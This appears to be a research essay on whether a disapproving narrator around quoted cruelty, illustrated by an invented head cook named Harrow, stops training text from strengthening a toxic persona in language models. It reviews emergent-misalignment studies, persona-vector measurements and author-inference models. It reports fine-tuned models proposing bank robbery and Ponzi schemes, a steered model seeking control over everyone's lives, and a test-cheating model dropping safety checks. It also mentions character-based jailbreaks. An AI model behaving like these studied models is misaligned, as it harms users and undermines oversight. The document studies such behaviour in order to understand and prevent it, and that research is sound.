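# Does a disapproving narrator stop harmful training text from strengthening a toxic persona?

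## The question and the concepts it needs

A language model learns to write by predicting text, and the text it learns from holds a good deal of cruelty: insults, threats, bullying, bad advice that someone gave in earnest. Much of this sits inside documents whose authors disapprove of it, such as novels, court reports and histories. Whether that disapproval changes what the model learns is an open experimental question. In the invented case below, a head cook named Harrow speaks to an apprentice, and two documents print his words. One admires him:

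> Harrow was the only man in that kitchen with the nerve to be honest. "You're slow, and everyone here knows it," he told the boy. "Cry if you like. Nobody is going to help you." That was how he turned boys into cooks, and he was right to do it.

The other condemns him:

> Harrow liked an audience when he went after the youngest. "You're slow, and everyone here knows it," he told the boy. "Cry if you like. Nobody is going to help you." It was a shabby thing to say to a frightened boy, and Harrow said it because he enjoyed it.

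Harrow's speech, which is identical in both documents, is the *harmful passage*. The text around it is the *frame*. *Stance* is the attitude the frame expresses toward the passage: it is endorsing in the admiring version, condemning in the other, and would be neutral if the frame only reported that Harrow spoke. The *narrator* is the voice that speaks in the frame. Harrow is a character whom the narrator quotes, and a model trained on the condemning document might learn from either of them.

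The question is whether two copies of one model would turn out differently if one were trained on many admiring documents and the other on condemning documents that contain the same harmful passages. Both copies would then do ordinary work as assistants, with no kitchen and no Harrow in the conversation. They could differ in their conduct or in the toxic persona direction, which is the pattern of internal activity that tracks a malicious or abusive character. If they differ in neither, the narrator's disapproval has no effect on the model's own character.

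### Next-token training

A model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, gives the formal definition: a language model is a conditional distribution p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so as to lower the loss

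L = −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

over the training documents. Each token adds a penalty, large if the model had thought that token unlikely and small if it had expected it.

This sum has no term for whether anyone approves of a token. In both kitchen documents, "Nobody is going to help you" adds its penalty, and the training step makes those words more likely in that position. The frame, including any disapproval it expresses, affects training in only two ways. The text before the speech is part of the context from which the model predicts the speech, and the narrator's own sentences are additional tokens that the model learns to predict.

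Developers apply this procedure in stages. *Pretraining* is the long first stage on general text. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a much smaller set. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) pretrained its models on 500 billion tokens, whereas *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned its models on a few thousand short stories. The form of the data can differ too. In pretraining, a document appears on its own. In the main *Story Imprinting* experiments, a user asks for a story and the model learns to produce it as its reply, so even the narrator's sentences are part of what the assistant says. An answer to the question at one stage may not hold at the other.

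### The assistant as one character among many

A model needs some representation of Harrow to predict his next line well, and some representation of the narrator to predict the sentence after his speech. Andreas argues that models do form such representations, though rough and imperfect ones, of both the agent who produced a text and other agents who appear in it.

Andreas illustrates the idea with a toy encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of propositions, some believe another, and some believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. He generated 10,000 ten-proposition articles, each by a single author, and trained a small network on them without author labels. A simple linear readout of the network's internal state at the fifth token then identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When he set that internal state to the average for one type of author, the network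 produced that type's propositions 89% of the time. The internal state therefore encoded the type of author and governed what the network wrote next. The articles contain no quotations, though, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model distinguishes a narrator from a person the narrator quotes.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, call the characters that a model can simulate *personas*. In their account, a model learns many personas during pretraining. *Post-training*, the fine-tuning that turns a raw text predictor into a product, then refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character who answers when a user types a question. They say they are unsure how complete this account is. Some evidence from inside the models supports the general picture. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) computed internal representations of 275 roles, from editor to jester,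 in three open models and examined where the default Assistant lies among them.

If the Assistant is one character and Harrow another, Harrow's manners might not carry over to the Assistant. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) gives this some support. It reports that the internal features typical of the Assistant persist when a model plays a role, but that the characters in stories it narrates lack them. Training can still carry traits from a character to the Assistant. In one *Story Imprinting* experiment, GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on 6,000 stories, none of which included an AI. In 100 of them, a helpful human adviser gave subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The fine-tuned model gave harmful advice in 16% of test conversations where the user turned rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. However, characters who resemble the Assistant have more influence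 on it. When helpful and dismissive characters had different verbal quirks, the Assistant took up the helpful character's quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive one's in about 10%. Harrow helps nobody, so this evidence suggests his influence would be weak, though perhaps not negligible.

Weak influences are a concern because of *emergent misalignment*, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of harmful examples. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in a single field, such as car maintenance, and then asked it unrelated questions. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on wrong car-maintenance answers suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. They use "misalignment" only for malicious intent to harm or control people,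 or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, so rudeness or error alone does not count.

Their explanation is based on personas. The model learned to simulate malicious characters during pretraining. Bad car advice is easier to predict if such a character is speaking, so training on it strengthens the character, and the model takes on the character's other habits too. Marks and his co-authors reduce the idea to asking, for each training example, what sort of character would give this reply to this input.

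Researchers identified the internal feature that most strongly controlled misalignment in GPT-4o and named it the toxic persona. In pretraining text, this feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Harrow's speech is a quotation of this kind. In the fine-tuning experiments, however, the model learned to give bad advice as its own answer rather than as a character's words. Those results therefore don't establish whether quoted cruelty strengthens the same persona, or whether a narrator's contempt for the speaker weakens the effect.

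The toxic persona feature was already more active in models whose fine-tuning data contained only 5% bad code or bad health advice, though their answers still scored zero for misalignment. This is a reason to look at the persona direction as well as conduct.

### Knowledge, reproduction and disposition

A model trained on Harrow's speech might gain *knowledge* of what he said, what bullying sounds like, and the fact that people bully apprentices. It might gain the ability to *reproduce* the speech, or write a similar one, when a user wants a villain's monologue. Or it might acquire a *disposition* to act like Harrow, and sneer at a user who asks for help with a recipe.

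A model can evidently learn about toxic text without being trained to produce it. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) continued the pretraining of a small open model, OLMo 1B, on about four billion tokens, roughly 5% of which came from toxic Reddit documents. They measured reproduction by scoring the toxicity of the model's continuations of 2,000 prompts. They measured knowledge by testing how well a simple classifier could use the model's internal state to tell toxic comments from harmless ones. Ordinary next-token training made the output markedly more toxic. Another version of the training kept the toxic tokens in the model's context but excluded them from the loss, so the model read them without learning to predict them. That model recognised toxicity better than the ordinarily trained one and produced less of it.

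Disposition needs its own test, because a model that continues a toxic prompt with more toxic text may only be predicting what such a text would say next. Tice and colleagues came closer to testing this. They pretrained models on varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave, then asked them, in the role of an AI assistant, to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. Extra documents about misbehaving AIs raised the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 51%, and extra documents about well-behaved AIs lowered it to 9%, so descriptions of behavior did change the models' behavior. However, on a second set of questions, for which nobody had generated matching documents, the good examples still reduced misaligned choices but the bad ones made no difference. The documents also described AIs, a subject much closer to the Assistant than a bad-tempered cook is.

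The question about narrators concerns only a model's disposition. A model that has learned how bullies talk can recognise a bully and help his target, and a novelist may want it to write a convincing cruel line. Both kitchen documents print the speech in full, so both should teach it. Asking the two models to finish Harrow's sentence would therefore reveal little about how either treats a user.

The hope that a model might learn about harmful text without becoming disposed to imitate it predates the present experiments. *The Pile* (2021), which introduced a large public training corpus, observed that a person who reads racist text does not immediately adopt its views and can decide not to. It argued that models with the same ability could learn from dirtier data, and even use it to "better understand what not to do", but it did not support this argument with an experiment on stance.

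### What a disapproving narrator is not

Philosophers distinguish using words from mentioning them, and the condemning document mentions words that Harrow uses. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) collected real hateful or false statements, each paired with a reply that repeats part of the statement in order to reject it. The longest run of words shared by a statement and its reply averages only 3.4 words. A harmful passage in a condemning document can run to a paragraph or more, and a longer passage accounts for a larger share of the training loss. The study also concerns whether a model can distinguish use from mention when it reads them. GPT-4, an older model, mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech. A newer model may correctly recognize the narrator's contempt and still pick up some of Harrow's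 traits from training.

A narrator's disapproval is different from a user's innocent purpose. In the best-known case of emergent misalignment, training on insecure code produced broad misbehaviour, but not when the data presented the code as educational, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts. In the educational data, the harmful text is still the Assistant's own reply and nobody condemns it, but the purpose makes the reply innocent. Marks and colleagues compare a child who is praised for bullying with one who is praised for playing a bully in a school play. A condemning narrator instead says that the speaker did wrong, so the success of an innocent purpose is at best indirect evidence about narrators.

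A warning label is closer to a disapproving narrator. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes documents that place examples of unsafe AI answers inside a special "mode", named with an invented marker. In one, an assistant tells someone with pain in the arm and jaw that it is probably muscle soreness. The marker is a fixed string, so a model can learn to behave badly only when the string is present. Harrow's narrator uses no fixed string. He expresses disapproval through phrases like "went after the youngest", and he would word it differently in the next story. Labels and narration can overlap, since the labelled documents also contain commentary that calls the behaviour harmful, and a narrator who ended every story with the same sentence would in effect be adding a label.

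Rewriting is a different intervention. If an editor replaced the speech with "Harrow insulted the boy", the model might well be better for it, but nobody could credit the narrator with the improvement, because the cruel words would be gone. Annotation can leave the words in place. The annotator instructions in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) distinguish texts that endorse, normalise or instruct harm from texts that merely depict, discuss or report it, and call for added reflections whose tone matches the category. Some people who build training data therefore already classify texts by stance. But their distinction differs from the one between Harrow's two narrators, because a flat report of his speech would count as depiction even though it condemns nothing.

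The stories in *Story Imprinting* were built more like the kitchen documents than any of these were. They began as dialogue, and a separate step added the narration, so the researchers could vary the narration while keeping the dialogue fixed. In one experiment, the narration used body language to hint that a helper liked or disliked working on spreadsheets, and that was enough to shift the Assistant's own stated preferences. The hints showed how the helper felt about the work, but not what the narrator thought of the helper.

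## How a toxic persona is measured inside a model

At each token, every layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers called an *activation*, which later layers use to predict what comes next. Researchers treat this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a *direction* in that space is a fixed pattern of numbers. To measure a toxic persona, they look for a direction along which activations move further when the model represents that persona more strongly. Some researchers search millions of directions that a program has extracted without targeting a particular trait. Others start from a written description of the trait and use examples to compute its direction.

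### Finding latent #10

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set. The set held 2.1 million directions, called *latents*, and at most 64 could be active at any one token. They trained the autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, the version before post-training, as it processed pretraining documents. The latents therefore reflect distinctions the model already drew in general text, before anyone trained it on bad advice.

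Next they ran 44 test prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. For each latent, they averaged the activation over all tokens except the system message (the developer's standing instructions) and subtracted the average before fine-tuning from the average after. They repeated this for nine misaligned models, eight trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code, and ranked the latents by their average rise. A latent's number is its rank, so #10 is the latent with the tenth-largest rise.

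A latent might become more active as a side effect of fine-tuning without influencing the model's answers. To test for influence, the researchers used *steering*, which means adding a multiple of a latent's direction to the model's activations as it writes. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 latents, then took the 40 that produced the most misalignment and raised the strength of each as far as they could while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less. Latent #10 produced the most misalignment in this second test. Adding its direction made the original model, which had never seen the bad advice, answer like a comic-book villain. When offered one wish, it asked for unlimited control over everybody's lives. Subtracting the direction from the misaligned models' activations suppressed their misalignment.

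The name "toxic persona" is the researchers' interpretation of the latent, based partly on the text that activates it. It responds to disreputable characters in pretraining text, and in real chat logs it is most active on passages that users had flagged as offensive and on *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to get round a model's rules. Many jailbreaks assign the model a rule-breaking character to play, while others use a pretext such as historical research. The latent's peak activation distinguished the character-based jailbreaks from ordinary requests with a score of 0.96 and from the other jailbreaks with a score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This is the best evidence that the latent tracks a type of character and not just an unpleasant topic.

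Nine other latents had a strong effect on misalignment, and several of them respond to sarcasm. One is active on satire in reported speech, and another on mocking descriptions of what not to do. A writer who ridicules Harrow with mock praise may therefore activate latents that a plain rebuke would not, even though both express disapproval.

### How well the latent predicts misalignment

Across the main fine-tuning experiments, the change in latent #10's activity separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. This is partly expected, because the researchers had picked the latent partly for its rise in nine of those models. In their other experiments, which are a harder test, the latent tracked misalignment less closely. GPT-4o fine-tuned on 6,000 coding answers that cheat their tests scored 0% on the misalignment evaluation, yet latent #10 was more active in it than in a model trained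 on honest code. The latent reflected something that the main evaluation missed, since the cheating model also gave confident answers more often to questions that required tools it could not access, and removed safety checks more readily.

Conversely, some models fine-tuned on ordinary human-written data gave misaligned answers even though latent #10 was barely active. These models were also rambling and incoherent, and Wang and colleagues think the cause was probably different from that of emergent misalignment. So for a model trained on condemning documents, a rise in #10 would be a warning even if the model seemed to behave normally, but the absence of a rise would not rule out misalignment.

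The researchers also tested their explanation that bad advice is easier to predict when a malicious character is speaking. They steered the original model with #10, without training it further, and measured its loss on each training set. The loss fell on all the sets of incorrect advice and rose on almost all the sets of correct advice, which fits the explanation. The same test would take little compute on the two kitchen documents. Steering might lower the loss on Harrow's speech in both, but raise it on the narrator's sentence about a frightened boy, because a toxic character would be unlikely to write that sentence.

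### Latents that fall

Fine-tuning on bad advice also makes some latents less active. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025), Tom Dupré la Tour, who had also worked on the GPT-4o study, examined the 1,000 latents whose activity fell the most. Many of the influential ones respond to answers, explanations or advice. The latent with the largest drop, #-1, is more active than any other latent on the marker that opens each assistant reply, and he called it the assistant persona. When he added its direction back to the misaligned models, the rates of misaligned and incoherent answers both fell below 1%.

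The reverse, subtracting these latents from the original model, often did little to make it misaligned. By contrast, adding the toxic persona's direction to the original model makes it misaligned, and subtracting it from a misaligned model reduces the misalignment. OpenAI therefore describes misaligned personas as actively causing misalignment and the assistant features as protecting against it.

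A model trained on documents with a disapproving narrator could thus show no rise in #10 and still have lost some protection. But a fall in #-1 would be hard to interpret. Subtracting this latent made answers more whimsical and creative, so training on any kind of fiction might lower it. An experimenter would need to compare the fall with the drop after similar training on harmless stories.

### Persona vectors

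Runjin Chen and colleagues started from the trait itself in *Persona Vectors* (2025). They worked on three traits, which *Where is the Mind?* (2026) lists as evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up). Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, give the recipe in detail. They write two contrasting instructions, for instance one that calls for evil answers and one that calls for harmless ones. The model responds to 20 prompts under five wordings of each instruction. A second model, acting as judge, scores each response from 0 to 100 for the intended character and for coherence, and the researchers discard those that fall short. They then average the activations at a chosen layer over the tokens of the surviving responses, separately for the two groups, and subtract:

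v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻

Here h̄⁺ is the mean activation for evil responses, h̄⁻ is the mean for harmless ones, and the *persona vector* v is the difference between them. The subtraction removes what the two groups share, such as subject matter, and keeps what differs. If the instructions were well designed, that is mostly evil, but it could include incidental differences in length or tone.

The *projection* of an activation a onto v is the distance that a extends along the direction of v:

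p = (v · a) / ‖v‖

The dot product v · a multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. For an invented example with three dimensions, suppose the activations average (4, 1, 2) for evil responses and (1, 1, −2) for harmless ones. The difference is v = (3, 0, 4), and its length is √(9 + 16) = 5. If a training reply gives the activation (2, 7, 1), its projection is (3×2 + 0×7 + 4×1) / 5 = 2. The 7 is the largest number in the activation, but it adds nothing to the projection because the evil and harmless averages are the same in that dimension.

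Chen and colleagues also used the vector to screen training data, by means of a *projection difference*. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give its formula as

v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

where x is a prompt, y is the reply in the training data, and y′ is the reply that the model would have given before training. If the model's own reply in the example has the activation (1, 3, −0.5), the two dot products are 10 and 1. The difference is 9, or 1.8 after dividing by the length of v. This training reply would pull the model towards evil. Had the model's own reply also scored 10, the difference would have been zero, since training would be asking for nothing more evil than the model already produces.

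For the kitchen documents, x would be the text before the speech, y the speech itself, and y′ whatever the model writes at that point. After reading that Harrow "went after the youngest", the model may well write something equally cruel, which would give a difference near zero. After the admiring opening, it may write something milder. The projection difference can therefore depend on the frame even when the speech is the same.

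A score that needs less computation leaves out y′ and projects only the training text onto v. Kowal and colleagues compared both scores with much slower methods that estimate each example's effect from the model's gradients. They fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama models on data that was half harmless and half misaligned, ranked the examples, and retrained after removing those with the highest scores. Both projection scores did well on bad medical advice and objectionable opinions. On mathematics problems with wrong solutions, which have little obvious connection to evil, the score without y′ sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples. Kowal and colleagues also warn that this score is high for text resembling what the model would write anyway, even though training on such text would change the model little.

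### When the directions form

Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested how early these directions appear by extracting persona vectors at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published its intermediate versions. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may exist even earlier, because the extraction method works only once the model can write coherent text. The evil vector reached its full steering effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the humour vector was still weak at the end of pretraining. A replication on Apertus-8B gave broadly similar results.

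Vectors from these early versions could also steer the finished chat model, which suggests that fine-tuning on harmful text strengthens or weakens a direction that already formed during pretraining. But the vectors kept changing. The earliest ones had a *cosine similarity* of only about 0.3 with the final ones, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. An experimenter who pretrained two models on differently framed documents therefore couldn't safely assume that one vector would work for both.

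A base model has not learned to follow instructions, so the researchers gave it a description of a character called Alex who means to cause harm, and asked what Alex would do in some situation. The resulting vector came from text about a third person, yet it steered the chat model's own replies, so representations of a described character and of the Assistant must overlap to some extent. Harrow's cruelty could therefore affect the Assistant through this overlap, and we can't tell from a high reading on the direction whose cruelty the model is representing.

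### Activation on reading and shift after training

Latent #10 has the same ambiguity. Wang and colleagues print some of the web passages that activate it most strongly. In one, airmen laugh about their wartime attacks. Another comes from a news report about the Ernies, an Australian award for the worst sexist remarks of the year, and quotes a slogan about rape that won some students the top prize. The report is a real counterpart of the condemning kitchen document because it prints offensive words to expose them, and it still activates the latent strongly.

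It would be a mistake to conclude that the report strengthened the toxic persona. The activation shows what GPT-4o represents as it processes the report, and the model has to represent a crude speaker in order to predict crude words, whatever the reporter thinks of him. The narrator question concerns a different quantity. If v̂ is the persona vector scaled to length 1, the two are

- activation on reading: v̂ · a₀(d)
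- shift after training: the average over q of v̂ · [a₁(q) − a₀(q)]

where d is a document, q is an ordinary request that has nothing to do with Harrow, and a₀ and a₁ are the activations of the model before and after training. Only the shift compares two models, and only the shift uses text in which nobody is cruel.

The two quantities could move in opposite directions. The condemning narrator adds that Harrow enjoyed frightening the boy, which makes Harrow a more vivid villain. The condemning document might therefore cause more activation than the admiring one when the model reads it, but a smaller shift after the model is trained on it.

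Kowal and colleagues' derivation of the projection difference shows exactly where the gap lies. In their fuller calculation, after one simplification, the influence of a training text on a direction is

vᵀ M g

Here g is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activation on that text. The matrix M is the product of two others, which describe how the activations on the test text and on the training text respond to changes in the model's weights. M therefore expresses how far a change learned on one text carries over to another. Kowal and colleagues derive the projection difference by replacing M with the identity matrix, which assumes that the change carries over in full. This assumption may be acceptable for ranking examples of bad advice, because the training text and the test text are both assistant replies. But it presupposes an answer to most of the question when the training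 text is a quotation in a story, because the narrator's disapproval might work precisely by keeping what the model learns about Harrow from carrying over to the Assistant.

Measuring the shift directly avoids that assumption, but very different shifts can have the same projection onto the persona vector. Suppose the vector is (3, 0, 4), as before, and training moves one model's average activation by (0.6, 0, 0.8) and another's by (3, 12, −1). Both shifts have a projection of exactly 1. The first model moved straight along the persona direction, with a cosine of 1, while the second moved mostly in other directions and has a cosine of about 0.08. Differences in direction also arise in practice. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found that in Qwen2.5 models, full fine-tuning, which updates all of a model's weights, moved activations about twice as far as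 LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. LoRA moved them towards the misalignment persona, while full fine-tuning moved them away from it. An experiment on narrators should therefore report the cosine as well as the projection, and train every condition by the same method.

There is also evidence that a shift of this kind helps cause misconduct. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing a persona direction from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%, while removing a random direction lowered it only to 4.4%.

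### The user's turn and the assistant's turn

The result also depends on where in a conversation the researcher takes the reading. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, studied a direction that tracks preference, which differs from a persona vector but raises the same problem. They had the open model Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks, and fitted a linear readout that predicts from its activations how much it favours a task. They then paired about 500 harmful requests with harmless versions, supplied a compliant reply to each, and read the score at the end of that reply. By default, harmful tasks scored 4.52 points lower than harmless ones. When an instruction told the model to play an evil character, harmful tasks scored 1.15 points higher.

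At the end of the user's message, the evil instruction shrank the gap in scores between harmful and harmless tasks but did not reverse it, so a researcher who measured only there would have missed the reversal at the other point. The two points did not always differ. A larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, showed no reversal at either, and when Gilg and colleagues used true and false statements instead of harmful and harmless tasks, telling Gemma to lie reversed the score at both.

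Documents like the two about Harrow have no turns, so a reading taken on them corresponds to neither position. The most informative place to measure for the narrator question is probably the start of the assistant's reply to an ordinary request, when the model is about to speak as the Assistant but has not yet written anything. Many studies average over the whole reply instead. *Persona Matters* (2026), for example, computed vectors from the prompt, the reply and the last token of the prompt, and used the reply version in its experiments. When a trained model writes nastier replies, an average over those replies reflects both its disposition and its processing of its own nasty words. Feeding identical replies to both models would remove the difference in wording.

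A readout can also fail once training has changed the character it is supposed to measure. Gilg and colleagues tested their preference readout on a version of Qwen fine-tuned into a sadist. Readouts fitted to either the default Assistant or the sadist predicted almost nothing about the other's preferences. If the persona projection stays flat after training on Harrow's speeches, the persona may not have strengthened, or it may now lie along a direction that the old vector doesn't capture. Extracting the vector again from the trained model would help distinguish these two cases.

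## Why a narrator's disapproval might or might not change what is learned

A shift along a persona direction shows that training changed the model, but not why. At least three accounts of what a model learns from the kitchen documents are plausible, and they lead to different predictions. In the *author-inference* account, training makes the model more like the kind of author who would write the whole document, so a condemning frame should keep the toxic persona from strengthening. In the *word-association* account, the model mainly learns which words follow which. Harrow's words are the same in both documents, so the frame should matter little. In the *quoted-character* account, the model learns that a man like Harrow talks this way, and the effect on the Assistant depends on how closely the Assistant resembles him.

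### Inferring the author

Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would produce a training example. They also describe a stricter view, in which fine-tuning works roughly like Bayesian updating. Each example is evidence about who wrote it, and hypotheses about the writer gain or lose weight according to how well they predicted the example.

Some invented numbers show what this would mean for Harrow. Suppose the model starts with a 10% probability that an author is toxic and 90% that he is decent, and that a toxic author is 20 times as likely to print Harrow's speech. Given the speech alone, the probability of a toxic author is

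(0.1 × 20) / (0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1) = 2 / 2.9 ≈ 69%

Now add the condemning frame. Suppose a toxic author who prints the speech would write such a frame 1% of the time, and a decent author who quotes it would do so 50% of the time. The probability becomes

(2 × 0.01) / (2 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.02 / 0.47 ≈ 4%

The speech favours a toxic author by 20 to 1, but the frame favours a decent one by 50 to 1. Together they bring the probability of a toxic author below the initial 10%, so the condemning document would leave the model slightly better than it was before training.

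Toxic people sometimes add a line of disapproval as cover, which makes the frame less convincing. If they did so 5% of the time, the frame would favour a decent author by only 10 to 1, and the probability of a toxic author would be 18%. Each such document doubles the odds that the author is toxic, so if the model treated ten of them as independent evidence about one author, the probability would reach 99%. In this account, condemnation protects the model only if it is stronger evidence of a decent author than the cruelty is of a toxic one.

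### From probabilities to gradients

Gradient training doesn't calculate any of these probabilities explicitly. In one very simple case, though, it has much the same effect. Imagine a model that is a mixture of two fixed authors, where training can adjust only one number, θ. This number sets the initial probability π of the toxic author through π = 1 / (1 + e^−θ). The slope of a document's log-probability with respect to θ is then

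r − π

where r is the probability of the toxic author given the whole document. For the speech alone, the slope is 0.69 − 0.10 = 0.59, so a training step strengthens the toxic author. With the condemning frame it is 0.04 − 0.10 = −0.06, so the step weakens him a little.

A real model has billions of adjustable numbers, and it can lower its loss without changing the balance between toxic and decent authors. It might memorise the speech, or assign it a higher probability even when the author is decent. It might also learn that toxic authors tend to write stories about kitchens, and apply this only to such stories. The calculation assumes that training instead changes a general estimate of the author, and that this estimate also governs the Assistant, who wrote neither document. Marks and colleagues consider the strict Bayesian view somewhat too strong for the evidence.

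### Learning the words

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* contrasts inference about the author with what it calls *accumulation*, in which training changes whatever helps with the narrow task and some of those changes happen to affect unrelated behaviour. The word-association account is a version of accumulation in which the narrator hardly matters.

The study tested the two accounts on one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using two training sets that contained the same insecure code. In one set, the requests presented the code as educational. Before training, the researcher calculated how the first training step on each set would change the model's preference for misaligned over aligned answers to unrelated prompts. The step on the set without this framing pushed harder towards misaligned answers in 69% of 75 groups of prompts, but the difference was only about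 7% of the push common to both sets.

The stated educational purpose shifted the first training step slightly in the direction that author inference predicts, but this advantage had disappeared or even reversed by the end of training. The finished models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time when trained on the plain code and 4.5% to 8.0% when trained on the educational version. This gives some support to word association, though misalignment was weak in this model and an educational purpose is not a condemnation. The push that both versions shared is also hard to interpret as learned malice, because a first step on ordinary chat pushed in the same direction, and slightly more strongly relative to its size.

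Another result from the same study favours inference. A fixed amount of bad data spread over four subjects caused more broad misalignment than the researcher could explain by the sum of the separate effects or the variety of the data. If training only reinforced particular wording, spreading the data should have diluted the effect. Inference can explain the increase, because someone who gives bad advice on several unrelated subjects is more likely to be malicious than someone who is wrong about one.

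The form of training text matters as well as its content. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, report that human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, while question-and-answer pairs derived from the same content did.

### Condemnation before and after the speech

A model predicts each word from the words before it, so the narrator's disapproval can change the loss on Harrow's speech only if it comes before the speech. In the condemning kitchen document, the clause about how Harrow "went after the youngest" comes before the speech and the remark that it was "a shabby thing to say" comes after, so only the clause can change that loss. If it leads the model to expect cruelty, the speech is less surprising and the model has less to learn from it.

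Developers already use text placed in front of documents in this way. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on a large language model, describes adding a line with each document's type, language, subject and source to make the text that follows easier to predict.

The two-author model shows how much the order could matter. The slope r − π is the sum of the changes in the probability of a toxic author as the model reads each part of the document. If the whole condemnation comes after the speech, the speech contributes +59 percentage points and the condemnation −65. If the condemnation comes first and is equally strong evidence, it lowers the probability from 10% to 0.2%, and the speech then raises it to only 4%.

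The total is about −6 points in either order. But when the condemnation comes last, that total is the sum of two large, opposite pushes that mostly cancel. In a real model they might not cancel, because they come from different sentences and can change different weights. The speech might strengthen the toxic persona while the condemnation only teaches the model to write condemnations.

A later condemnation could still have some effect, since the model must learn to predict it. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on educational web pages, placing labels such as the page's address or a quality score before or after the text. To match the general ability of a model trained on 100 billion tokens without labels, a model needed 60 billion tokens with the best labels in front and 80 billion with the best labels at the end. They suggest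 that predicting a label at the end may lead the model to form a better internal summary of the document as it reads. They measured general ability, not character, but their results are a reason not to dismiss a closing condemnation.

Krasheninnikov et al. (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, came closer to testing whether a marker changes how far a model accepts a statement. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements that each said a made-up alias stood for a famous person and carried one of two random tags. One tag marked statements that agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the training data, and the other marked statements that contradicted them.

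The researchers then trained the model on new statements with the same tags, but without questions and answers to check them against. The model still relied more on statements with the trustworthy tag when answering questions about the aliases. Its training loss on the two kinds of statement was almost identical, so a frame can affect what a model learns from a passage without making the passage easier or harder to predict. When the tag came at the end of the statement, the effect disappeared on direct questions about who an alias was and weakened on questions like those in the training data.

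Two of their other results are less encouraging for a disapproving narrator. Statements with the untrustworthy tag made the model slightly worse at answering questions than no statement at all, so it had partly absorbed them. Another test replaced the tags with the plain words "is" and "is not". The model's answers showed better absorption of the "is" statements when it was asked directly who an alias was, but not when it was asked about attributes such as the country where the person had lived. An explicit denial therefore did not reliably stop the model from linking the alias to the person, though these were small models learning facts, and a character trait may behave differently.

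### Using and mentioning cruel words

Author inference and the quoted-character account both require the model to distinguish Harrow's use of his words from the narrator's mention of them. Under author inference, a model that missed this distinction would treat the narrator as a second bully. The quoted-character account requires it because the model has to attribute the speech to the right person.

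Gligorić and colleagues found that GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 23% of replies that corrected misinformation, in addition to its errors on replies to hate speech. It wrongly flagged corrections as misinformation more often when they contained quotation marks (25%) than when they didn't (about 10%). The researchers had expected this, because people who quote word for word tend to repeat harsher language.

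When the researchers explained the distinction, gave examples and told GPT-4 to reason step by step, the share of replies it wrongly flagged as hateful fell from 8.9% to 1.6%. GPT-4 could therefore make the distinction but often didn't without such a prompt, and ordinary next-token training doesn't include one. Newer models probably do better, but even occasional errors could matter. In the invented example, if the model overlooked the condemning frame in one document out of five, the average probability of a toxic author would be 0.2 × 69% + 0.8 × 4% ≈ 17%, higher than the initial 10%.

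### The speaker's resemblance to the Assistant

Training a model on descriptions of a character can change how it plays that character. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so, but the model answered in German when the researchers told it to respond as Pangolin.

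If Harrow's speech works in the same way, the model will sneer when asked to play Harrow, or perhaps another tyrannical cook, but will answer a request for a recipe as politely as before. The narrator's opinion would make little difference. The same speech from an AI adviser would be more dangerous, because the Assistant is an AI adviser too.

The narrator might still have an indirect effect by changing what Harrow is like. In the admiring document he is an honest mentor who turns boys into cooks, while in the condemning document he is a man who enjoys frightening children. We expect the Assistant to be honest and to teach, so the admired Harrow is closer to it, even though he says the same words in both documents. If an experiment found that condemnation was protective, this explanation would fit the result as well as author inference does. To separate the two, the experimenter would have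 to keep the description of Harrow the same and change only the narrator's judgement of him.

### Character as a latent variable

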